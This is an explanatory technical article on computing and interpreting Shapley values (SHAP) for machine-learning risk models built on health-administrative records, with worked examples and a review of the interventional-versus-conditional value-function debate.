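# Shapley Values for Machine-Learning Models Trained on Health-Administrative Records

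## Administrative health records, risk models and the Shapley value

Administrative health data are the records that hospitals, physicians, pharmacies and insurers create in running and paying for care, such as insurance claims, hospital discharge abstracts, prescriptions and patient registries. Health systems train risk models on these records to estimate which patients are likely to enter hospital or suffer a complication over the coming months or years. A model can have several hundred inputs, or features. People who use the model to plan services want to know which features drive its predictions, so researchers commonly rank the features by their Shapley values. A Shapley value is one feature's share of the gap between a single prediction and a baseline. The rule for calculating these shares comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide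 a joint payoff among players. Researchers usually apply it through SHAP, a framework and software package for explaining model predictions.

### What the records contain and lack

Health researchers work mainly with two kinds of administrative record, claims and discharge abstracts, according to *Emergency department performance assessment using administrative data*. A claim is a bill that a provider sends to an insurer, so a claims file covers only what providers billed to that insurer. A discharge abstract is a coded summary of a hospital stay, drawn from the medical record. *Discharge Abstract Database (DAD) metadata*, from the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), describes a collection of these abstracts covering discharges, deaths and transfers from acute hospitals in every province and territory except Quebec. The database codes diagnoses using a Canadian edition of the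 International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10).

The main attraction of administrative health records is their coverage. ResDAC's *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021) estimates that Medicare, a US public insurance program, enrolls over 98 percent of adults aged 65 and over. In Ontario, Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting adverse outcomes due to diabetes complications with machine learning*, built a model on 1,567,636 people, more than 95 percent of those in the provincial diabetes registry who were alive at the start of 2006. Electronic health records, which clinicians keep to care for patients, are more detailed but usually cover only the care provided by the organization that keeps them. A health system's own record will miss an admission to a hospital outside its network unless the two exchange data, while the patient's insurance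 claims will include it (*Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes*).

The claims and abstracts lack clinical detail. Most administrative datasets have no imaging, physicians' notes, laboratory results or clinical measurements. Ravaut and colleagues suspect that their model overpredicted risk among the patients it ranked highest partly because the data lacked body mass index, smoking status and biomarkers. Medicare claims don't include blood pressure readings or cancer stage, and the prescription file has no diagnosis codes, so researchers often have to guess why a drug was prescribed. Australian claims have similar gaps. *Using general practice clinical information system data for research* notes that the record of a general practice visit omits the reason for the visit, and that a prescription the patient never filled leaves no record.

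What counts as administrative data varies from place to place, so it is worth checking before comparing two studies. The Ontario team could link diabetes-related laboratory results to its claims. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Osteoporotic Fracture Risk Prediction Using Administrative Health Data* (Hansen, Leth and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of seven fracture models, excluded any model with laboratory values as not purely administrative. According to *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach* (Stucki, Kohler and Boes, 2025), many health systems hold either diagnoses or costs but not both. Stucki, Kohler and Boes had to join a Swiss insurer's claims to the national hospital registry before they could train models to recognize 32 diseases from outpatient care. Ontario's prescription claims cover only people aged 65 or over and people on social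 assistance, so for most 50-year-olds a count of zero prescriptions means only that the province did not pay for any.

Analysts fill some gaps in the records with proxies. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, the number of diabetes prescriptions stands in for the severity of the disease, and the number of blood-sugar tests for how closely doctors monitored it. Adding features from prescription and claims records to survey data raised the model's AUC by 0.050. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance.) Proxies do not always make up for missing data. Liu, Oloko-Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Atrial Fibrillation Ablation Outcomes*, used US claims to predict whether a procedure for irregular heartbeat would succeed, and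 reached an AUC of only 0.528. They point to missing clinical variables, such as the size of the left atrium. Ranking that model's features would only order variables that barely predict the outcome.

Every field also depends on somebody's decision to seek, provide or bill for care. A condition enters the claims only after a clinician diagnoses it, and ResDAC warns that hypertension, depression and diabetes often go undiagnosed. Its rule of thumb is that information is of better quality when it affects payment. Ravaut and colleagues add that administrative data reflect both a patient's health and their dealings with the health system. A feature such as the number of specialist visits therefore mixes illness with access to care, and no model or explanation method will separate the two afterwards.

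### From a patient's history to features and a label

A risk model is trained on a table in which each row is an instance, meaning one patient as seen at one date. One column holds the label, which records whether the outcome occurred, and each of the other columns is a feature. Analysts take the features from an observation window in the patient's timeline and the label from a later target window. A buffer, a period that supplies neither, may separate the two windows.

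Ravaut and colleagues used an observation window of two years, a buffer of three years and a target window of three months, then moved the whole arrangement forward a quarter at a time. Two neighboring instances of the same patient look like this:

| Observation window | Buffer | Target window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan 2011 – 31 Dec 2012 | 1 Jan 2013 – 31 Dec 2015 | 1 Jan 2016 – 31 Mar 2016 |
| 1 Apr 2011 – 31 Mar 2013 | 1 Apr 2013 – 31 Mar 2016 | 1 Apr 2016 – 30 Jun 2016 |

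The buffer makes the model predict three years ahead. Without it, the model could use the series of appointments just before an amputation, which would improve its accuracy but be of little use to a planner. Even a short-range model needs some gap, because records arrive late. Under CIHI's schedule, provisional data on discharges from April to June 2024 became available in mid-September, and the complete file for the year to March 2025 was due only in July 2025.

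The lookback period is a compromise. The seven fracture models that Hansen and colleagues reviewed used periods from seven months to fifteen years. In Ontario, a longer observation window would have allowed fewer instances in the eleven years of data, and early experiments favored two years. Some evidence suggests that recent history holds most of the predictive information. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025), a benchmark on structured electronic health records, found that the five features with the largest contributions all came from the year before the prediction.

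For each complication, the Ontario label is positive if the target window contains at least one hospital or ambulatory visit with a matching ICD-10 code. The label marks when a patient sought care, because the data do not record when the complication began. The window is only three months long, and positives make up only 1.08 percent of test instances for cardiovascular events and 0.04 percent for retinopathy.

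The eleven years allow up to 24 instances per patient. Because the team split both the patients and the calendar years into training, validation and test sets, a training patient could supply at most 16 instances and a test patient at most four. The test set has 1,046,122 instances from 265,406 people, so any average over its rows includes near-repeats of the same patients.

Most of the features are counts. The Ontario team grouped events by type (visits by specialty, prescriptions by drug) and counted each type over the last month, quarter, half-year and so on, producing features such as the number of ophthalmologist visits in the last month. It added the time since the latest event, the gaps between events, and comparisons with patients of similar age, sex and immigration status, and kept about 700 features that improved performance on the validation set. Liu and colleagues used 785 simpler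 yes-or-no features, one for each three-digit diagnosis code that appeared in the two years before the procedure. The choice of features affects any later ranking because, with nested windows, one visit last week adds to the monthly, quarterly and yearly counts at once, so several columns contain some of the same information.

### The models in outline

Logistic regression is the simplest model in common use here. It adds up the features, each multiplied by a coefficient, and treats the total as the log-odds of the outcome:

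$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the patient's feature values, and the $b$ terms are coefficients that the training procedure estimates. A risk of 10 percent has log-odds of about −2.20, and a risk of 24 percent has log-odds of about −1.15. If the coefficient for prior admissions is 0.5, each further admission adds 0.5 to a patient's log-odds, whatever the other features are. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting risk. One more admission raises a risk of 10 percent to about 15.5 percent, and a risk of 50 percent to about 62 percent.

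A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits. A small tree might first separate patients who were admitted in the last year from those who were not, then split only the admitted group by age. Each patient ends up in one leaf, which holds the predicted value. In this tree, age doesn't affect the prediction for patients who were not admitted but may greatly affect it for those who were, so the tree has no single coefficient for age.

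Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. A random forest averages trees that are each trained on a different random part of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Its output is a starting value plus one leaf value from every tree, and for a yes-or-no outcome this sum is normally in log-odds. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular libraries for gradient boosting.

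Boosted trees have done well on administrative health records. Ravaut and colleagues also tried recurrent neural networks and transformers, but XGBoost beat them by a relatively large margin. Harish, Ravaut and colleagues, in *Developing Machine Learning Algorithms on Routinely Collected Administrative Health Data*, describe four Ontario models, all boosted trees, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.85. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* reached a similar conclusion about LightGBM on count features, comparing it with transformers and pipelines that use large language models. However, a model with hundreds of trees and thousands of leaves has nothing like a coefficient to show how a feature affects its predictions, so Shapley values are used to attribute the predictions to features.

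### Dividing one prediction between two features

Suppose a model has only two features, prior admission and age, and predicts a 24 percent risk of readmission for a particular patient. Suppose also that the expected prediction is available for every state of partial knowledge about this patient:

| What is known about the patient | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Prior admission only | 16% |
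| Age only | 12% |
| Prior admission and age | 24% |

The gap to explain is 14 percentage points. If the admission comes first, it raises the risk by 6 points, from 10 to 16 percent, and age then adds 8. If age comes first, it adds 2 points and the admission then adds 12. Nothing in the problem favors either order, so Shapley's rule averages each feature's contributions over the two orders. The admission's share is (6 + 12)/2 = 9 points and age's is (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

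Splitting the interaction between the two features gives the same answer. Separately, the features add 6 and 2 points, but together they add 14 rather than 8. The extra 6 points exist only because the patient has both characteristics, so each feature gets half of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, proved that splitting every interaction equally among the features involved in it always gives the Shapley value.

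In game theory the features are players and the table above is the game, a function $v$ that gives the worth of every group. Chen (2022), in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, illustrates it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work, and asks what each should earn. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

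The sum runs over every group $S$ that does not include $i$, including the empty group. The bracket is the difference $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are two such groups, each with weight 1/2, as in the example. With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

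Hiding one feature at a time is simpler than computing the Shapley value, but it can give no credit to the features that produced a prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". As a medical example, suppose a model flags any patient who has at least one of two diagnosis codes. Each code has a 1/2 chance of being present, independently of the other. Before either code is known, the chance of a flag is 3/4. A patient with both codes is certain to be flagged, even if one code is hidden, so hiding them one at a time gives both codes zero credit. The Shapley value gives each code 1/8, and together they account for the rise from 3/4 to 1. Health records contain many features that duplicate each other in this way.

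Seven hundred features form about 5 × 10²¹⁰ groups, too many to enumerate for an exact calculation. Chen's survey covers 24 algorithms that avoid full enumeration, some by sampling and some by exploiting the structure of a particular type of model. The formula also assumes that the prediction for each group is already known. For a real model, the analyst has to choose a value function, the rule that determines what the model predicts when only some features are known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice as non-trivial.

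### The axioms

The argument for averaging over orders is that it is provably the only rule that satisfies all four of the following conditions.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole gap, as 9 and 5 add up to 14. Symmetry means that two features that make the same difference to every group receive equal shares. If age alone had also raised the expected risk to 16 percent, each feature would have received 7 points. Under the null player condition, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the dummy axiom, a feature that makes no difference to any group receives zero.

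Additivity is less intuitive. It requires that when two games with the same players are combined, each player's share equal the sum of its shares in the separate games. If the admission receives 9 points in one model and 3 in another, it must receive 12 in a model that adds the two predictions. Additivity is debatable as a principle of fairness and looks more like a bookkeeping convention. It is very convenient for tree ensembles, because the prediction is a sum over trees and Shapley values can be calculated for each tree separately.

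The list of axioms varies between texts. Shapley's original list had three, with the null player condition folded into efficiency (Sobolev, *Shapley value*). Young showed that a single monotonicity condition can replace additivity and the null player condition (*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*). Roughly, if a player's contributions to every group are at least as large in one game as in another, its share must also be at least as large. Lundberg and Lee build on that version in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their local accuracy corresponds to efficiency and their consistency to monotonicity. A third property, missingness, gives no credit to a feature absent from the input.

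All these results take the game $v$ as given. They show that the division is the only one with certain properties, but they don't show whether $v$ was a sensible choice or whether the model predicts well.

Shapley published his idea in 1953, but it was slow to reach hospital data. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought it into machine learning in papers of 2010 and 2014, and it spread widely only after Lundberg and Lee's paper and the accompanying Python library. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a base value plus one contribution per feature. They also showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three properties they set out.

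### One patient and a whole population

Everything so far concerns a single prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions from its features. In the Ontario design, the unit is the instance, so a test patient with four instances has four sets of Shapley values, which can differ as the patient ages or accumulates visits.

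A ranking of top features describes the model across many patients, not its prediction for one patient. In logistic regression, for example, the coefficient for prior admissions is the same for everyone, but the contribution of prior admissions to one prediction also depends on how many admissions that patient had and on what the analyst compares the patient with. Tree ensembles have no coefficients, so analysts usually describe the model across patients by averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values over a sample.

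*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) trained a LightGBM model on the hospital database MIMIC-IV. The model's baseline was −1.2554 in log-odds, or a readmission risk of about 22 percent. One patient in the test set was 57 years old, with two admissions in the previous year, nine diagnoses and fifteen medications. Prior admissions made the largest contribution of any feature, adding 0.122 to this patient's log-odds and so multiplying the odds of readmission by about 1.13. The number of medications lowered the log-odds slightly, by 0.027.

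Over the whole test set of 62,285, prior admissions again ranked first, with an average size of 0.085, roughly four times that of the next feature. This agreement is unsurprising for such a dominant feature, but it may not hold for lower-ranked features or other patients. Because the average ignores sign, it could include positive contributions for patients with several past admissions and negative ones for patients with none. An average size also cannot show that fifteen medications lowered the prediction for this 57-year-old.

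## Choosing a comparison and calculating values for linear models

A fitted model returns a prediction only when every input column has a value. To calculate the expected risk for a patient when only age is known, the analyst has to fill in the other columns. They have to decide what replaces the unknown features, which patients the replacements come from, and also whether to explain the prediction in log-odds or as a probability. These choices can lead to quite different Shapley values for the same patient and model. Sarpong and Commey write that the choice of value function, the rule for handling unknown features, is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

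Suppose a model uses age and the number of emergency visits, and only the patient's age, 80, counts as known. Under the interventional value function, the analyst keeps the age at 80, copies in the visit count of each patient in the background data in turn, young or old, and averages the predictions. Under the conditional value function, the visit counts come only from patients who are themselves about 80. In symbols,

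$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the patient's values for the known features $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds values of the remaining features drawn from the background data. The two functions agree when the features are independent of one another. In health records they seldom are, since 80-year-olds tend to have more visits and more admissions than 30-year-olds. Tree ensembles allow a further option, the path-dependent value, which takes its averages from the training patients in each branch.

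The word "interventional" is easy to misread. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for this value function and specifies that the intervention changes the numbers fed into the model. Setting the age input to 80, for example, changes only what the model computes. The resulting Shapley values don't show what would happen if a patient's drugs or visits changed.

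### The formula for a linear model

For a linear model the interventional value has a simple formula. Write the model as $f(x)=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n$ and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background data. Averaging over the unknown features replaces each of them by its mean:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=b_0+\sum_{j\in S}b_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}b_j\mu_j$$

When feature $i$ becomes known, the term $b_i\mu_i$ changes to $b_ix_i$ and every other term stays as it was. The difference is the same whichever features came before, so averaging over orders changes nothing:

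$$\phi_i=b_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the mean, however strongly the features are correlated. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives the same formula for conditional Shapley values, but only for independent features.

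Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so the formula applies to it directly. Take an invented model for hospital admission in the coming year:

$$\text{log-odds}=-6+0.05\cdot\text{age}+0.8\cdot\text{prior admission}+0.3\cdot\text{emergency visits}$$

Prior admission is 1 for patients admitted in the last year and 0 for everyone else. We explain the prediction for an 80-year-old patient with a prior admission and three emergency visits.

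| Feature | Coefficient | Patient | Background mean | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | 80 | 60 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 |
| Prior admission | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 |
| Emergency visits | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 |

Putting the three means into the model gives baseline log-odds of −2.73. The contributions add up to 2.43, which raises the log-odds to −0.30, the model's prediction for this patient.

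Age has the smallest coefficient but the largest contribution, because a coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. If the analyst recorded age in decades, the coefficient would be 0.5 and the patient would be 2 units above the mean, which again gives 1.00. A 60-year-old would get zero for age, however well age predicts admission, because 60 is the mean age. Absent features also contribute. A patient with no prior admission gets 0.8 × (0 − 0.15) = −0.12, a small reduction because most patients have no prior admission.

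### Which patients to compare with

The mean in the formula is calculated from the background data, so the choice of background patients determines what the Shapley values explain. Comparing the 80-year-old with the whole population helps explain why this patient's risk is higher than most people's, and much of the reason is age. A geriatric service might prefer to know why the risk is higher than that of other patients of the same age. Suppose its background patients have a mean age of 80, a 0.30 rate of prior admission and a mean of 0.8 emergency visits. The baseline rises to −1.52, age now contributes nothing, the admission contributes 0.56 and the visits contribute 0.66. The prediction is still −0.30 because the model and the patient are the same, but age has gone from the largest contribution to the smallest.

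In a linear model, changing the background population shifts a feature's Shapley values by the same amount for every patient. The age contributions of an 80-year-old and a 70-year-old differ by 0.50 with either population. It is therefore safer to say how two patients' contributions differ than to say how much age matters for one of them.

The background can also be a single reference patient. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favor this version because the analyst can fit the reference to the purpose. In their example, a rejected loan applicant has little use for an explanation based on age. If the reference applicant is the same age as the real one, age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference and readers have to keep it in mind. A row of zeros,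 a common default in other fields, is a poor reference here because in a claims file it would describe a newborn with no doctor visits.

*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) tested balanced background data on a clinical mortality model. The rarer outcome made up 8.8 percent of cases in the original background data and half in the balanced version. Balancing changed the ranking of variables, although the most and least important ones, such as blood urea nitrogen, age and oxygen saturation, stayed roughly where they were. It also removed most of the odd points in the plots, such as a patient whose age contribution ran against the general trend. The paper takes this as a reason to balance. But a tidier plot is weak evidence that the values are more accurate, and a balanced background compares each patient with a population in which half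 the people have the rare outcome, unlike any population a health system serves.

The size of the background sample also affects how stable the values are. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) drew repeated background samples from MIMIC-III, an intensive care database, to explain a deep learning model. The summed variance of the values for age was 153 with 100 patients in the background, 22 with 500, and 11 with 1,000. The variance for heart rate fell more slowly, from 27 to 9 to 5. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that some software replaces the sampled rows with a few weighted cluster centers, which also changes the comparison population.

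With a linear model, this problem is easy to estimate and avoid. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the mean age of 100 random patients will typically be off by 1.5 years, which shifts every patient's age contribution by 0.075. With 10,000 patients, the error is a tenth as large. Since the formula uses only the means, the analyst can use the whole training set. In data like Ontario's, where one patient can supply several rows, an analyst who wants to compare against the average patient should use one row per patient.

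### Log-odds or probability

On the probability scale, the patient's risk rises from 6.1 percent at the baseline to 42.6 percent, or about 36 percentage points. The log-odds contributions of 1.00, 0.68 and 0.75 do not translate into shares of that increase, because the curve that turns log-odds into probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Adding age first raises the risk by 9 points, from 6.1 to 15.1 percent, while adding it last, after the admission and the visits, raises the risk by 21 points, from 21.4 to 42.6 percent. The effect of age on the probability therefore depends on the order, as in the two-feature example with an interaction, even though this model has no interaction term.

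Shapley's rule can still divide the 36 points by averaging over the six orders. With a single reference patient at the mean values, age gets about 15 points, the admission 10 and the visits 11. But these shares can no longer be calculated from each coefficient separately. For another 80-year-old with average values on everything else, age would get only 9 points, although its log-odds contribution would be 1.00 for both patients. Converting the log-odds contributions to probabilities one at a time is a mistake, because a log-odds of 1.00 corresponds to a risk of 73 percent, which no patient in this example has. The contributions can be converted to effects on the odds, which age multiplies by 2.7, the admission by 2.0 and the visits by 2.1.

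The 6.1 percent baseline above is the risk at the average log-odds, so a report should not call it the average risk in the population. The two can differ for the same reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. For example, two patients with risks of 1 and 50 percent have an average risk of 25.5 percent, but their average log-odds correspond to a risk of 9.1 percent.

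The best scale depends on the purpose. Probabilities can hide evidence near 0 and 1. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two redundant cues support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same compression occurs near 0, where most predictions for rare outcomes lie. A rise in log-odds from −7 to −6 nearly triples the risk but adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Averages on the probability scale will therefore depend heavily on the few patients at high risk. That may suit a planner who wants to forecast admissions, since predicted probabilities add up to an expected number of cases. Log-odds are better for describing how the model combines its features across all patients.

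SHAP's general-purpose explainer can convert a model's probabilities to log-odds before it calculates the Shapley values. The 2026 audit used this option and first limited all probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, because log-odds are not finite at 0 or 1. This limit can affect the results when outcomes are rare. Only 0.04 percent of the Ontario test instances were positive for retinopathy, which is four times the lower limit, so many patients could have predicted risks below it. Raising all of those risks to 0.0001 would erase the differences between them.

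### How correlation moves credit

The choice between interventional and conditional values matters when features are correlated. Let $x_1$ be a patient's number of admissions and $x_2$ the number of emergency visits, both standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The model is $f(x)=x_1$, so it uses only admissions. The patient is one standard deviation above the mean on both features.

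| What is known | Interventional prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Admissions only | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency visits only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only where visits alone are known. The interventional calculation fills in admissions from the whole population, whose mean is 0. The conditional calculation fills them in from patients with the same number of visits, whose admissions average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean (assuming a linear relation between the two). Averaging over the two orders gives interventional values of 1 for admissions and 0 for visits. The conditional values are (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for admissions and (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 for visits, so visits receive 40 percent of the credit even though the model does not use them.

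Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for two standardized features with coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)\qquad\phi_2=b_2x_2+\frac{\rho}{2}(b_1x_2-b_2x_1)$$

When the model uses both features, correlation moves their conditional values closer together. With coefficients of 2 and 3, a patient at 1 on both features gets interventional values of 2 and 3 but conditional values of 2.4 and 2.6. The results are stranger when a patient's features fall on opposite sides of the mean. If the patient in the table had visits one standard deviation below the mean, admissions would get 1.4 and the unused visits −0.4. In effect, the low visit count makes high admissions more surprising, so admissions get more credit.

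### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues regard credit for an unused feature as a plain error. In their simplest example, a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which is an exact copy of $x_1$. Conditional values split the credit equally between the two features. This breaks no axiom, because the axioms apply to the game $v$, and in the conditional game $x_2$ does make a difference when it is added before $x_1$. But a reader who sees a non-zero value will assume that the model depends on the feature. Janzing and colleagues therefore treat the inputs as causes of the output, which they are inside a computer, and use the interventional value function, which describes what happens to the output when some inputs are set by hand.

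Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but found it hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is itself the right quantity, and that attempts to improve on it make things worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a small medical dataset. They trained a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression a year later. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could mistake such credit for evidence of discrimination, even when the model does not use that characteristic.

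Their other objection is practical and matters a great deal for health records. The obvious way to estimate a conditional average is to average over the patients who match on the known features. If every value a patient has is unique in the data, the patient matches no one else, and knowing any one feature determines the prediction. The first feature in an order then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Accepting near matches avoids the problem, but the values then depend on how close a match must be. Counts in claims data repeat more often than laboratory measurements do, but with 700 features hardly any patient will have an exact match on more than a handful of informative ones.

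### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues argue that if only a patient's age is known, the best guess at the model's output should use what age reveals about the patient's other features. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, meaning the model's average output given that age. Filling in the visit count of a random 30-year-old, regardless of the patient's age, ignores that information.

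They propose several ways to estimate the conditional distributions. One treats all features as jointly normal, another keeps each feature's own distribution and models only the dependence as normal, and a third gives more weight to patients in the training data who resemble the patient being explained. In simulations with a linear model and three normal features, all of these came closer to the true conditional values than the independence assumption did when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Weighting similar patients, the only one of the three that doesn't assume any normality, worked well only when few features were known. This is discouraging for administrative data, where most columns are yes-or-no codes or counts full of zeros and fit a normal distribution badly.

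The simulations cannot settle the dispute because each side measured error against the value its own method estimates. Aas and colleagues used the conditional value. Janzing and colleagues found interventional values far more accurate in linear experiments, but they measured error against $b_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the interventional value.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer tests that depend less on the definition. They are concerned that interventional calculations feed the model combinations of values that never occur. In claims data the nested windows guarantee this, since combining values from two patients can produce five visits in the last month and none in the last year. A model has learned nothing about such a patient, so its output could be anything. In one experiment, the correct answer was known from how the data were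 made. Most records had 20 features that agreed with one another up to some noise, but in 1 percent of records the first five features contradicted the rest. A tree-based detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values produced far fewer errors.

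The same paper shows that interventional values can miss a model's indirect dependence on a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people, presumably by using other columns that are correlated with sex. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. They also retrained a model on every subset of ten features from survey data about drug use, and found that the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional value. Conditional values thus measure how much information a feature carries about the outcome, at least when the model predicts well.

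The part of this criticism about impossible combinations of visit counts does not apply to linear models, because the prediction is a weighted sum and its average depends only on the features' means. Such combinations are a problem for models that are strongly nonlinear in regions without data. The objection about hidden dependence still applies fully to linear models.

### Kumar's objection and Chen's reply

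Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the criticisms from both sides and conclude that neither value function gives a sound general measure of importance. They also argue that interventional values are open to abuse because they depend on impossible inputs. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real people's data but not on the spliced inputs that the explainer tests.

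One objection to conditional values is that adding a redundant column changes them. In the readmission example from the previous section, prior admission received 9 points and age received 5. Suppose we add a third column that duplicates prior admission, such as a flag for any inpatient claim. It carries no new information, so every conditional prediction stays the same. But the Shapley formula for three features gives 4 points to each admission column and 6 to age. Age now ranks first only because the data record prior admission twice. Even combined, the two admission columns receive 8 points, less than the original 9. Because administrative data contain overlapping counts, this objection is serious for anyone who ranks features by conditional values.

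Two further objections apply whichever value function the analyst picks. First, the baseline may not correspond to a real case, since nobody has 0.15 prior admissions, and people who ask why a risk is high usually have a more specific comparison in mind. Second, a large positive Shapley value does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, with $x$ normally distributed around 0. At $x=1$ the Shapley value is +2, but the prediction is at its maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers it. The sign of the coefficient shows whether increasing a feature would raise the prediction in a linear model, but the Shapley value alone cannot show this in other models.

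Chen and colleagues reply that the disagreement comes from expecting one measure to serve every purpose. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and support this view with three tests on linear models.

The first used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US health survey, with 25,535 participants from 1999 to 2014. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, with an AUC of 0.772. The researchers left body mass index (BMI) out of the model but included it in the explanation. Its interventional value was zero for everyone, but its conditional values were nonzero because BMI correlates with the features in the model, and those features received less credit as a result. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. An auditor who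 suspects that a model uses an excluded characteristic through proxies would want to see the credit given to that characteristic, although the researchers concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

For the loan test, the team trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the population mean, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This result was certain in advance, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly $b_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so no other ranking can do better. The test still fairly illustrates the purpose of interventional values, which is to predict how this model would respond to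 different inputs. It does not show whether an applicant who made the changes would become more likely to repay.

Conditional values did better in the third test. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, and both outperformed a random order. The Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, including some that affect the response. The conditional ranking recovered more of these genes because conditional values give the dropped genes some credit.

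The team got a similar improvement in recovering the true genes when they kept interventional values but replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Both methods succeeded partly because all 40 causes in the simulation were among the measured columns, which is not guaranteed in claims data.

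The reply answers the charge that the two value functions contradict each other. It does less about duplicated columns, which disturb conditional values whatever the purpose. Rozenfeld rejects the compromise altogether. With two features, Rozenfeld shows, the conditional value is the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature drives the second and one in which the second drives the first, and both cannot hold. That is a good reason not to read conditional values as causal effects. It is less of an objection for someone who only wants to know how informative a feature is. (Some variants of the Shapley value start from an explicit causal graph instead.)

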